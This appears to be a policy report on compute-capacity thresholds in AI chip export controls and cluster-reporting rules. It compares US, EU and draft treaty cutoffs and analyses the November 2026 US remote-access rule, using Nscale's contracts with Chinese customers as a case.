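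Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, which would have cost $3.4 billion at the launch price. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for developers, in 29 days. A cluster a third as large needs about three months, which is still practical, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster, so the government would have heard about the run only from the developer.

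In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed detailed rules to carry out the order. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) kept the figure of 10^20 but dropped the condition that all machines be in one data center, which a company could have avoided by splitting its machines between neighboring sites. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Companies above the line would have had to report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the line would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

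BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The small number also helped legally, because US agencies must study a rule's effect on small businesses unless they can certify that it will not significantly affect many of them. By the measure BIS used, a small business in this industry has at most $47 million in annual revenue, about what a company would earn by renting out 1,340 H100s all year at $4 an hour. No company of that size could have come near the cluster threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. A separate 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers had no size floor.

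California's Senate Bill 1047 used the federal figure and would have applied to anyone operating a cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The operator would have had to identify any customer that used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down that customer's work. Initially, this meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Because the bill set cutoffs for both the operator and the customer, it would have exempted Amazon's small customers from these requirements, but also any large customer of a mid-sized neocloud.

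Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their cost and scale when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to clusters. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a cluster well below the California threshold could have trained them in a few months.

### Limits on chip purchases

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule limited how many chips companies and countries could buy. Close allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were largely shut out. Most exports to the remaining countries needed a license, and the licensed chips counted against the destination country's cap.

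BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) exempted small buyers by letting an exporter send one final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP, or 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license. A government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described this as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". That was true of a single year's allowance, which would take 172 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and nearly five years to perform 10^26.

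However, an annual limit on purchases does not limit the total a company owns. A buyer that used the whole allowance each year would have 5,100 H100s after three years. It could also buy 3,400 within a few weeks by ordering in December and January. Ten companies with the same hidden owner could have bought 17,000 a year, enough to complete 10^25 FLOP in 17 days if they put the chips on one network. BIS anticipated some of these workarounds. The exemption excluded sales through distributors, since such sales would have made it harder to see who got the chips, and recipients had to tell BIS when they reached the limit.

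Exporters also had to notify BIS before any exempt shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to JD Supra. That is about 200 H100s. A buyer could have avoided the advance notice by splitting its 1,700 chips into nine smaller shipments, much as bank customers split deposits, but it would still have had to report reaching the annual limit.

The country caps were much higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the basic cap as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and explains that a government could double it by making certain commitments to the United States. The cap was a total for 2025 through 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* adds that BIS would normally have refused licenses above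 the cap. The chips Megaspeed brought into Malaysia in November 2025 alone, about 44,000 H100e, would have used almost nine tenths of the country's basic three-year allocation.

Large operators could avoid the country caps if BIS approved them as "validated end users". BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an approved company got its own allocation, so its chips no longer counted against the host country's. The owner of the chips had to apply and name any other companies that ran the building or controlled access to the servers. It might also need written assurances from those companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that a national operator from a country outside the group of close allies could have up to 320,000 GPUs through 2027 if it met strict security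 requirements. That was more than six times the basic cap for a whole country.

Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a universal status that let them place up to 25% of their AI compute outside the allied countries, and up to 7% in any single country outside that group. For Google, which had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, 7% is 350,000 H100e, and for CoreWeave it is about 60,000. The limits would have kept most of each company's compute in allied countries but done little to restrict how much a very large company could build in Malaysia or Brazil.

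Most of the Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, the month of the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. There is therefore no real evidence of how many small buyers would have used the exemption honestly and how many would have set up extra companies.

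### Staff, turnover and designation

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for important industries, bases its cutoff on company size. It covers cloud and data center providers, among many others, if they are at least medium-sized under the EU's general definition. A company reaches that size if it has at least 50 employees, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The directive covers some other services, such as internet domain registries, at any size.

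This is a low cutoff for a company that rents out its own AI chips. A little over 300 H100s, rented all year at $4 an hour, bring in €10 million, and they cost about as much to buy. The imagined neocloud with 40 employees would be well above the cutoff. But a reseller with 40 employees could sell €100 million of access a year and still count as small, because it owns no chips and may have almost nothing on its balance sheet. A regulator worried about front companies would not want to exempt such a reseller.

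Turnover still has some advantages. Companies already report it to tax authorities, and the EU definition counts linked companies together, so a business can't easily avoid the cutoff by splitting into subsidiaries. But turnover is only weakly related to AI. A web host with 60 employees and no AI chips is covered, and a rise in rental prices can push a company over the cutoff even if it adds no chips. Covering the web host makes sense for cybersecurity, since a break-in there can harm its customers too, but the same cutoff would be a poor way to find training runs.

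Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has no fixed cutoff for its strictest supervision of technology suppliers to banks and insurers. Three EU financial authorities designate the suppliers they consider critical, based on how much damage a failure would do, how important the customers are and how easily those customers could switch to another supplier. The law has applied since January 2025, and the authorities published their first list in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but no neoclouds.

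A company cannot avoid designation by splitting itself up, since the authorities judge a corporate group as a whole. They can also consider factors that no single number measures. A compute regulator could designate a company such as Fluidstack because of its customers, or Megaspeed because of its unexplained growth. But designation is slow. The authorities first had to collect data on the contracts of thousands of financial firms, and a company they intend to designate has six weeks to object. A typical neocloud more than doubled in size in the ten months between the law's start date and the first list. A regulator can also designate only companies it already knows exist, so designation works best alongside a registration rule with a low cutoff.

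The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, has different aims. It is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) also describes criteria to help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control. The judgment depends mainly on who owns the provider and which laws apply to it, so a small American reseller could do worse than a large French cloud company.

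### A treaty that starts at 16 chips

The lowest capacity cutoff, 16 H100e, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Every cluster above that size would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues do not think the political will for it exists yet.

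Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this cutoff because such a cluster would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach the banned 10^24. Few private individuals own that many chips, but a single server rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips is far above the cutoff, and three ordinary H100 servers in the same building also exceed it. The rule would therefore apply to many universities and companies that have never trained a large model. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely.

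The draft's definition makes it fairly hard to split a cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job over any network. Owners may not rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring. The draft also sets a separate limit on memory, equal to that of 16 H100s, because chips with a lot of memory are useful for training across many small sites. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has less than a sixth of the H100's speed but more memory, so 14 of them are enough to cross the memory limit, while it would take 107 to cross the limit based on speed.

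How low a cutoff can go depends on what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. Their draft mentions an alternative that starts with sites above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and extends to those above 10,000 over the next thirty, but they worry that this would give governments time to hide chips.

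A national regulator with a less drastic purpose has little reason to set its cutoff as low as 16 H100e. If it only wants to know who could train a model with 10^25 FLOP within a year, it can ignore clusters below 800 H100e. The lower cutoff would add thousands of reports of little use to it, and many owners of one or two racks would probably not realize the rule applied to them.

### The levels compared

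The table converts each capacity cutoff into H100e. The times assume 16-bit training at 40% utilization, with all the chips on one network.

| Rule and status | Level as written | H100e | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty (draft) | 16 H100e per cluster | 16 | 50 years |
| Diffusion Rule, advance notice (rescinded) | 3.2 million TPP per shipment | 200 | 4 years |
| US remote-access rule (in force since November 2026) | 12 million TPP | 758 | 386 days |
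| Diffusion Rule, low-volume exemption (rescinded) | 26.9 million TPP per year | 1,700 | 172 days |
| Diffusion Rule, country cap (rescinded) | 790 million TPP | 50,000 | 6 days |
| US order on data center permits (2025) | 100 megawatts | 68,000 to 111,000 | 3 to 4 days |
| Diffusion Rule, doubled country cap (rescinded) | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 | 3 days |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked), BIS reporting proposal (never final), SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 3 days |
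| Diffusion Rule, national operators (rescinded) | 320,000 GPUs | 320,000 | 1 day |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest. The treaty would put nearly all serious AI computing under inspection, so its threshold is just above hobbyist scale. The low-volume exemption was meant to spare universities and small companies from needing a license. The cluster threshold in the executive order was meant to identify the few projects at the frontier, and the caps limited how much compute a country or company could accumulate. A regulator should check that its purpose matches that of the original rule before copying one of these numbers. For example, the executive order's threshold would exempt practically all small operators.

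The number format can change these results by a factor of two or more. The executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their bit length. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed but 50,500 at their 8-bit speed. Nvidia also advertises a speed with sparsity, a method in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. That doubles the 8-bit speed and reduces the number of chips needed to 25,300. In its 2024 proposal, BIS ruled out using the sparsity figure by adding the words "without sparsity". It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, since counting it as one would have doubled the number of chips needed. It did not specify whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

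The number format does not affect who a cutoff in TPP or H100e covers, but it does affect training time. With 8-bit numbers, 1,700 H100s need about 86 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, instead of 172. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization, so their 16 chips would need 20 years instead of 50. A cutoff in TPP has the further advantage that BIS's instructions specify the format. If a chip supports several, the exporter reports the one that gives the highest TPP.

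### How a fixed cutoff drifts

Each new generation of chips reaches a fixed cutoff with fewer chips. Here a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s:

| Chip | 10^20 operations per second (16-bit) | 26.9 million TPP | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 320,000 | 5,400 | 51 |
| H100 (2022) | 101,000 | 1,700 | 16 |
| GB300 (2025) | 40,000 | 680 | 6 |

The GB300 also handles 4-bit numbers quickly, so its official TPP may be higher and the number in the middle column lower.

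More operators cross a fixed cutoff as the world's compute grows. At the end of 2024 the world had about 7 million H100e, enough for at most 69 clusters at the executive order's cutoff. A year later it had 20 million, enough for 198. If the total triples again in 2026, the maximum will be close to 600. The real numbers are much lower because much of the world's compute is in smaller clusters, but they have probably grown similarly. A cutoff that BIS expected to affect no more than 15 companies in 2024 could have covered many companies besides the frontier developers within a few years.

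This problem has arisen before in export controls. A rule in the Federal Register (2004) describes controls on technology for computers above 28,000 "millions of theoretical operations per second", or 28 billion operations per second. A single H100 is more than a thousand times as fast, even at the 64-bit precision common in scientific computing. BIS later raised such cutoffs and in 2006 replaced the unit with weighted teraflops. Without these changes, the controls would eventually have covered technology for ordinary office computers.

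Whether drift is a problem depends on what the cutoff is for. A site with 40,000 GB300s can do the same work as one with 101,000 H100s, so a regulator that wants to see every operator capable of a given training run should include both. The longer list is then correct, though expensive. A power cutoff drifts the other way and would miss more of these operators as chips become more efficient.

Better training methods create the opposite problem by forcing the regulator to lower its cutoff. At the threefold improvement that Nesov estimates for 2026, a cutoff of 32,500 H100e would have to fall to about 10,800. The world's compute may also have tripled by then, so the new cutoff would be a ninth of the old one as a share of the total. The number of companies above it could rise very quickly, even if the regulator only wanted to keep covering the same AI capabilities.

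### Indexing, review and relative cutoffs

An indexed cutoff changes by a formula written into the rule. If the low-volume exemption had tripled each year with the world's stock of AI compute, it would have risen from 1,700 H100e in 2025 to 5,100 in 2026 and 15,300 in 2027. This would keep the number of licenses fairly stable and let companies plan ahead. But by 2027 an exempt buyer could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 19 days with one year's purchases. Indexing to market size is therefore a mistake if the rule is meant to limit what small operators can train, though it is reasonable if the rule is meant to limit paperwork.

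A formula based on progress in training methods would lower the cutoff instead, but nobody can measure that progress precisely enough to put it in a law. Nesov's threefold estimate is one person's judgment, and even if it is right for 2026, a single new technique could make it wrong for 2027.

Periodic review leaves the decision to officials. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly, and BIS expected the updates to limit how many new companies came under the rule, which meant raising the cutoff. But BIS left the figure of 10^20 unchanged in its only proposal before the order was revoked. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS set country caps for three years, which it said would give companies predictability, and planned to review them annually after that. It declined to set later figures because the technology was changing too fast.

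Scher and colleagues give their treaty's technical body more power by letting its director immediately change the size at which clusters are covered if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This would allow a fast response to a new training method. A national regulator could do the same by issuing temporary cutoffs that its legislature or a minister has to confirm. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, especially neoclouds that sign ten-year leases. A rule could reduce that uncertainty by making the first duty after an emergency change very light, such as reporting a chip count.

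A relative cutoff adjusts automatically as the world's compute grows. A rule could bind every operator with more than 0.1% of the world's AI compute, a threshold that was about 20,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and may be 60,000 a year later. It could instead bind the 50 largest operators, which would fix the number of companies the regulator had to supervise. Like indexing to the market, though, both versions let the largest exempt cluster grow every year. They also require a reliable estimate of the world total or a reliable ranking of operators. An operator knows how many chips it has, but it cannot know whether it is the 50th or the 51st largest, and even Epoch AI's estimates could be off by many places that far down the list. To identify the 50 largest, the regulator would have to collect chip counts from many more than 50 companies.

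The best cutoff for overseeing training runs is probably one in H100e or TPP that adds up all chips under common control, with a yearly review and a power to lower it quickly. Publishing the calculation behind the level, such as 32,500 H100e for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would make the review easier, because officials and companies could argue separately about the size of the run and the time allowed. A rule that keeps compute from named customers needs a different unit, one that measures how much compute a customer gets rather than how much the operator owns.

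## A cutoff in force: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States put a cutoff into force on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if it knows the data center will give a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, about the capacity of 758 H100s. The rule applies regardless of the size of the company that runs the data center.

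The rule covers customers with head offices in embargoed countries, even if the chips they use are elsewhere, such as in Norway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as a restriction on data centers in those countries. More than 20 countries are under the embargo, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but in practice the rule mostly affects China, whose companies reportedly rent 670,000 H100e remotely.

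BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. The threshold and the method for counting toward it could therefore still change. The rule uses "super intelligence" where older rules use "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the term.

### How the rule reaches a rental

The new rule narrows but does not fully reverse BIS's 2009 position that cloud computing is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The license covers the supply of chips to the data center, not the rental itself.

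This would do little about chips already in place if export law covered only shipments. But it also covers "in-country transfers", which include a change in what a chip is used for, even if the chip never leaves its rack. A data center that starts serving a large Chinese customer has changed the use of its chips, so the duty can arise long after the original sale:

| Situation | Who needs the license |
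|---|---|
| A supplier sells new chips, knowing they will serve such customers above the threshold | The supplier |
| A data center starts serving them later, with chips it already has | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer |
| A data center was already serving them before the rule came out | The data center, within 90 days |

Morrison Foerster adds that a company holding the chips can need a license even if it took no part in the original purchase.

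Attaching the duty to the chips also gets around the lack of US authority over foreign data centers. The United States claims authority over Nvidia's chips everywhere, including those made in Taiwan, because their manufacture depends on US technology. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content does not apply here, so the rule still covers the chips when they are built into a foreign-made server.

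The second row of the table is vague about who must apply. At Narvik, Nscale runs the servers and Microsoft sells access to them. If Microsoft rented 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, Microsoft would know the customer, but Nscale would be the operator. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so Nscale could not safely ignore Microsoft's customers. BIS could resolve this by requiring the company that sells to the final user to apply.

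The rule probably doesn't cover chips in the United States. BIS describes it as a control on overseas data centers, and a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia is not an export. If so, a company in Shanghai could still rent 2,000 H100s there, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover remote access itself.

### The threshold in chips and dollars

The number of chips that it takes to pass 12 million TPP depends on the model:

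| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300, by its 8-bit speed | 39,600 | 304 |
| GB300, by its 4-bit speed | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so the threshold is a little over four racks by 8-bit speed and just under three by 4-bit speed. The lower number probably applies, since exporters have to report whichever format gives the highest TPP. The Rubin chips that Nscale plans to install at Narvik are faster, and one or two racks may be enough to reach the threshold.

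Renting 758 H100s at $4 an hour each costs about $27 million a year, which is a large contract for a small neocloud but a minor one for Amazon. The small providers that SemiAnalysis tracks but does not rate average perhaps 5,000 H100e each, so a provider of that size would need a license if it rented 15% of its chips to Chinese customers. For comparison, 758 H100e is 0.015% of Google's fleet. The 2023 executive order's reporting threshold for clusters was 133 times as high as the license cutoff.

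Almost every company outside China that rents out more than 758 H100e therefore has to check who its customers are, although only those with large Chinese customers have to apply for anything. BIS can bind these companies without listing them or measuring their market shares, but it doesn't know who they are. It learns about an operator when the operator applies or a supplier asks about it, so it may not learn about one that quietly serves a Chinese customer. A separate duty to register would give BIS a list to check applications against.

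The threshold is low compared with what frontier training takes. BIS says it wants to control computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models, but 758 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. A customer just below the limit at one data center could perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, roughly half of what GPT-4 took. The threshold is easier to justify as a control on running finished models, because a few hundred chips can serve many users.

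### Linked data centers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together when applying the threshold. Otherwise, an operator could stay under it by renting the same customer 700 H100s in each of five buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The connection can be purely digital, so sites on different continents may count as one.

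Large cloud companies build their networks to work this way. Amazon or Google may have to add up Chinese companies' use across much of the world, and could pass 12 million TPP with ordinary business customers. A small neocloud with five unconnected buildings could rent Chinese companies 757 H100s in each, or 3,785 in total, without a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the compute for these customers separate from the rest. The legal advice is sensible, but it will also help some operators stay under the threshold.

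A large training run needs fast connections among its chips, and sites with such connections are hard to pass off as unlinked. A company that only runs a finished model can put an independent copy in each building. The test should therefore work better against training than against running models, although the low threshold makes more sense for running models.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together, so a cautious operator will add up their use. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". If the limit is per customer, a data center could rent 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. If it covers all of them together, the second such contract would put the data center over the limit.

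A customer can still split its work among unrelated operators that don't know about each other. Egan and Heim's scheme was meant to detect this by having operators compare their customer lists. Without a similar check, the main obstacle to splitting is the limited number of sellers. Chinese companies would need at least 884 unlinked data centers to keep all of the 670,000 H100e they reportedly use now without licenses. If each of the 209 providers on SemiAnalysis's 2025 list rented them 757 H100e from one site, they would have about 158,000 H100e, less than a quarter of that amount. The total could be higher because some providers have several sites, but splitting probably could not preserve most of the business.

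### What a supplier has to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge". Under US export law, a company knows something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. This amounts to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, although the rule is about chips.

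Whether a sale is legal depends on what the supplier knows at the time. Suppose a server maker finds no sign that a cloud company in Singapore has Chinese customers and sells it 1,000 GB300s, but six months later the cloud company signs a Chinese customer. The sale was legal, and the duty now falls on the cloud company. If the cloud company says nothing, the supplier may not find out until it asks questions about the next order.

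The test also covers the ultimate parent's head office, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It could still rent through a front company with hidden owners if the operator doesn't check ownership closely or chooses not to. A company that its Chinese founders have moved to Singapore also seems to fall outside the rule if its head office and its ultimate parent's head office are really there, even if most of its engineers are in Beijing.

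### The exemption for recommendation systems

No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the access only for such systems and that reporting requirements apply.

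The exemption could cover a lot of compute. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, depends on recommendations and also develops its own AI models. An operator normally cannot see whether a customer is using its chips for recommendations or to develop models. The same B200s could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Steady use and heavy traffic between servers would be only weak evidence of language model training, because companies also train recommendation systems.

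An operator will mostly have to rely on the customer's word. BIS could make the customer's claims easier to check by requiring a recommendation customer to use its own separate servers, so the operator would at least know which machines to watch.

### The license for shipments to five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final users are. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up somewhere else. The 12 million TPP threshold applies only to the data center control, so even a small order can need this license.

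Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Their shipments still involve monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The two parts of the rule combine like this:

| Operator and location | License because of the country | License to serve Chinese customers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
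| Amazon in Singapore | No, only reports | Yes |
| CoreWeave, if it built in Malaysia | No, only reports | Yes |
| A Malaysian neocloud in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Nscale in Indonesia | Yes | Yes |
| Nscale in Norway | No | Yes |

The exemption depends on nationality rather than size, so it treats CoreWeave the same as Amazon. But the hyperscalers are all American and many regional neoclouds are not, so in practice it favors the largest companies. The delay may hurt non-American neoclouds more than the paperwork does. If the world's compute triples in a year, a neocloud that adds no chips for six months loses about 40% of its market share.

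This helps a regulator in Washington because customers in Southeast Asia who cannot wait for a regional cloud will move to American companies, which are easier to inspect and take to court. Displacement would then raise coverage. But the rule could also push neoclouds into neighboring countries that are not on the list. BIS can add countries, but it will probably do so only after the chips have started going there.

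Megaspeed is the obvious example of what BIS hopes to catch. Under the new rule, the supplier of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia in November 2025 would have needed a license, so BIS would have seen the order before the chips arrived instead of reconstructing it from trade records. The exemption for American companies is based on the assumption that they will not divert chips and will notice if a customer does. That assumption is worth checking, because Megaspeed's supply chain included American companies.

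### ByteDance's chips in Glomfjord

Nscale's data center at Glomfjord, Norway, shows how the rule applies to an actual contract. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) traces the contract through the documents for Nscale's planned New York stock listing. One is a $105 million loan agreement for 2,304 B200 chips, which names a cloud services contract with a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. Neither the agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance, but the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary.

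Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025 (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*), or about $24 million out of $33 million. A company with $33 million in revenue is a small business by the measure BIS used in its 2024 reporting proposal. Regulators writing a rule for large operators would have had no reason to include Nscale that year.

The computing power at the site is:

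2,304 × 36,000 = 82.9 million TPP

This is almost seven times the threshold. Spring would exceed it with 334 of the chips, or about one in seven. The site has about 5,200 H100e, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in eight weeks or 10^26 in a year and a half. That is useful to a company that cannot buy these chips at home, though it is not a frontier cluster.

Spring's address is in Singapore, which is not under an embargo, so a check of the customer's own country would have found nothing wrong. The new rule requires Nscale to check the ultimate parent, ByteDance, which has its head office in China. Dividing the chips into separate networks would not help, because everything in one data center counts. Unless Spring uses the chips only for recommendations, Nscale can get a license, reduce Spring to 333 chips, end the contract, or carry on and accept the consequences.

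Nscale must obtain the license, not just apply for it, by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. BIS decides case by case, so the outcome is hard to predict. Nscale will have to apply for ByteDance's access in both Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nscale declined to comment, citing the rules on publicity before a stock listing.

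A supplier that ships more servers to Glomfjord for the same Spring contract would now need a license too. Before September 2026 the supplier might have believed that Spring was an ordinary Singapore company, but the press has since named Spring's parent, and the supplier would find it hard to deny knowing about the parent.

### What lawyers dispute

The Financial Times reported that the Glomfjord arrangement was legal, which fits BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. But Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. For any operator that signed such a contract in 2024 or 2025, a license for future access would not settle whether the earlier access was legal.

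The penalty for missing the 90-day deadline is also unusual. A data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off its chip supply than a fine. One possible reason is that the legal basis is weaker for services that were already running. If Spring keeps doing what it did before, Nscale could argue that the use of the chips has not changed, so there has been no transfer that needs a license. BIS could answer that it does not need to win this argument, because a neocloud could not survive without buying Nvidia's next generation of chips.

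Morrison Foerster also questions the scope of the deadline and how it interacts with the recommendation exemption, and advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. Companies have good reason to comment, because an operator that misjudges whether two of its data centers are linked may need a license it never thought to request.

### Reactions and enforcement

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive and Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. The scandal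 may have affected the rule's timing but probably not much of its content, since the rule runs to 132 pages and lawyers had long expected one.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after BIS released the text, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would do what was necessary to protect its rights. The rule does not cover Chinese-made chips, so it gives Chinese companies another reason to buy them.

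One objection is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This need not make the rule worse, and the Treasury has long experience with sanctions. But BIS will have to answer the questions about linked data centers and decide the license applications.

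Enforcement may be the rule's weakest point. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about enforcement capacity, compliance costs and the choice of countries. The Megaspeed case supports the doubt about capacity. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and still had a criminal investigation open two years later. The new rule applies to numerous similar companies, most of them abroad and many unknown to BIS.

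BIS hopes to get help from other governments by threatening them. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. The threat could persuade Malaysia or Singapore to inspect data centers more often, but it could also make them less willing to share what they find, since evidence of evasion might count against them.

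The rule has already affected some deals. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, canceled a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the rule came out, according to Faisal. At $4 an hour per chip, that sum would pay for about 4,300 H100s for one year or 1,400 for three, so the contract was probably above the threshold either way.

By contrast, EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reported on December 1, 2026 that Nscale had deals with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies, at different stages of completion. Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, which is 20 to 30 times the threshold, depending on the number format. Nscale would need one license to bring the chips into the country and another to let Tencent use them. It may expect BIS to grant both, or it may have made the contracts conditional on the licenses.

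Nscale can probably survive a refusal. It expects its largest customer's share of revenue to fall below 20% in 2026, from 52% in the first half of the year, as its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow. A smaller neocloud that still gets most of its income from one Chinese customer has much more to lose by applying, and BIS is less likely to have heard of it.

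## Fitting duties to the size of the operator

A rule can bind several hundred operators without imposing the same duties on each. Notifying the government that a company exists takes a few days' work a year, while protecting a customer's model from theft takes specialist staff. The table lists six duties a regulator could impose. The dollar figures come from the cost tables for a January 2024 US proposal on identifying cloud customers (Federal Register, 2024). Those tables value a manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157. The last column is a rough judgment.

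| Duty | Cost to one operator | Fixed or growing | What a ten-person neocloud could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | $1,700 to $3,600 a year, if it asks as much as the proposal's annual certification | Fixed | All of it |
| Customer identification | $9,400 to set up, $4,900 to $39,600 a year to update, $39 per new account | Mostly fixed | Most of it, using a supplier's program |
| Records of large rentals | No separate estimate; low, since billing needs the same data | Grows with large customers | All of it |
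| Reports to government | $4,100 to $11,000 a year | Grows with reportable customers | Reports based on invoices |
| Security standards | No estimate; probably the most expensive | Mostly fixed | A basic audit, but not defense against state hackers |
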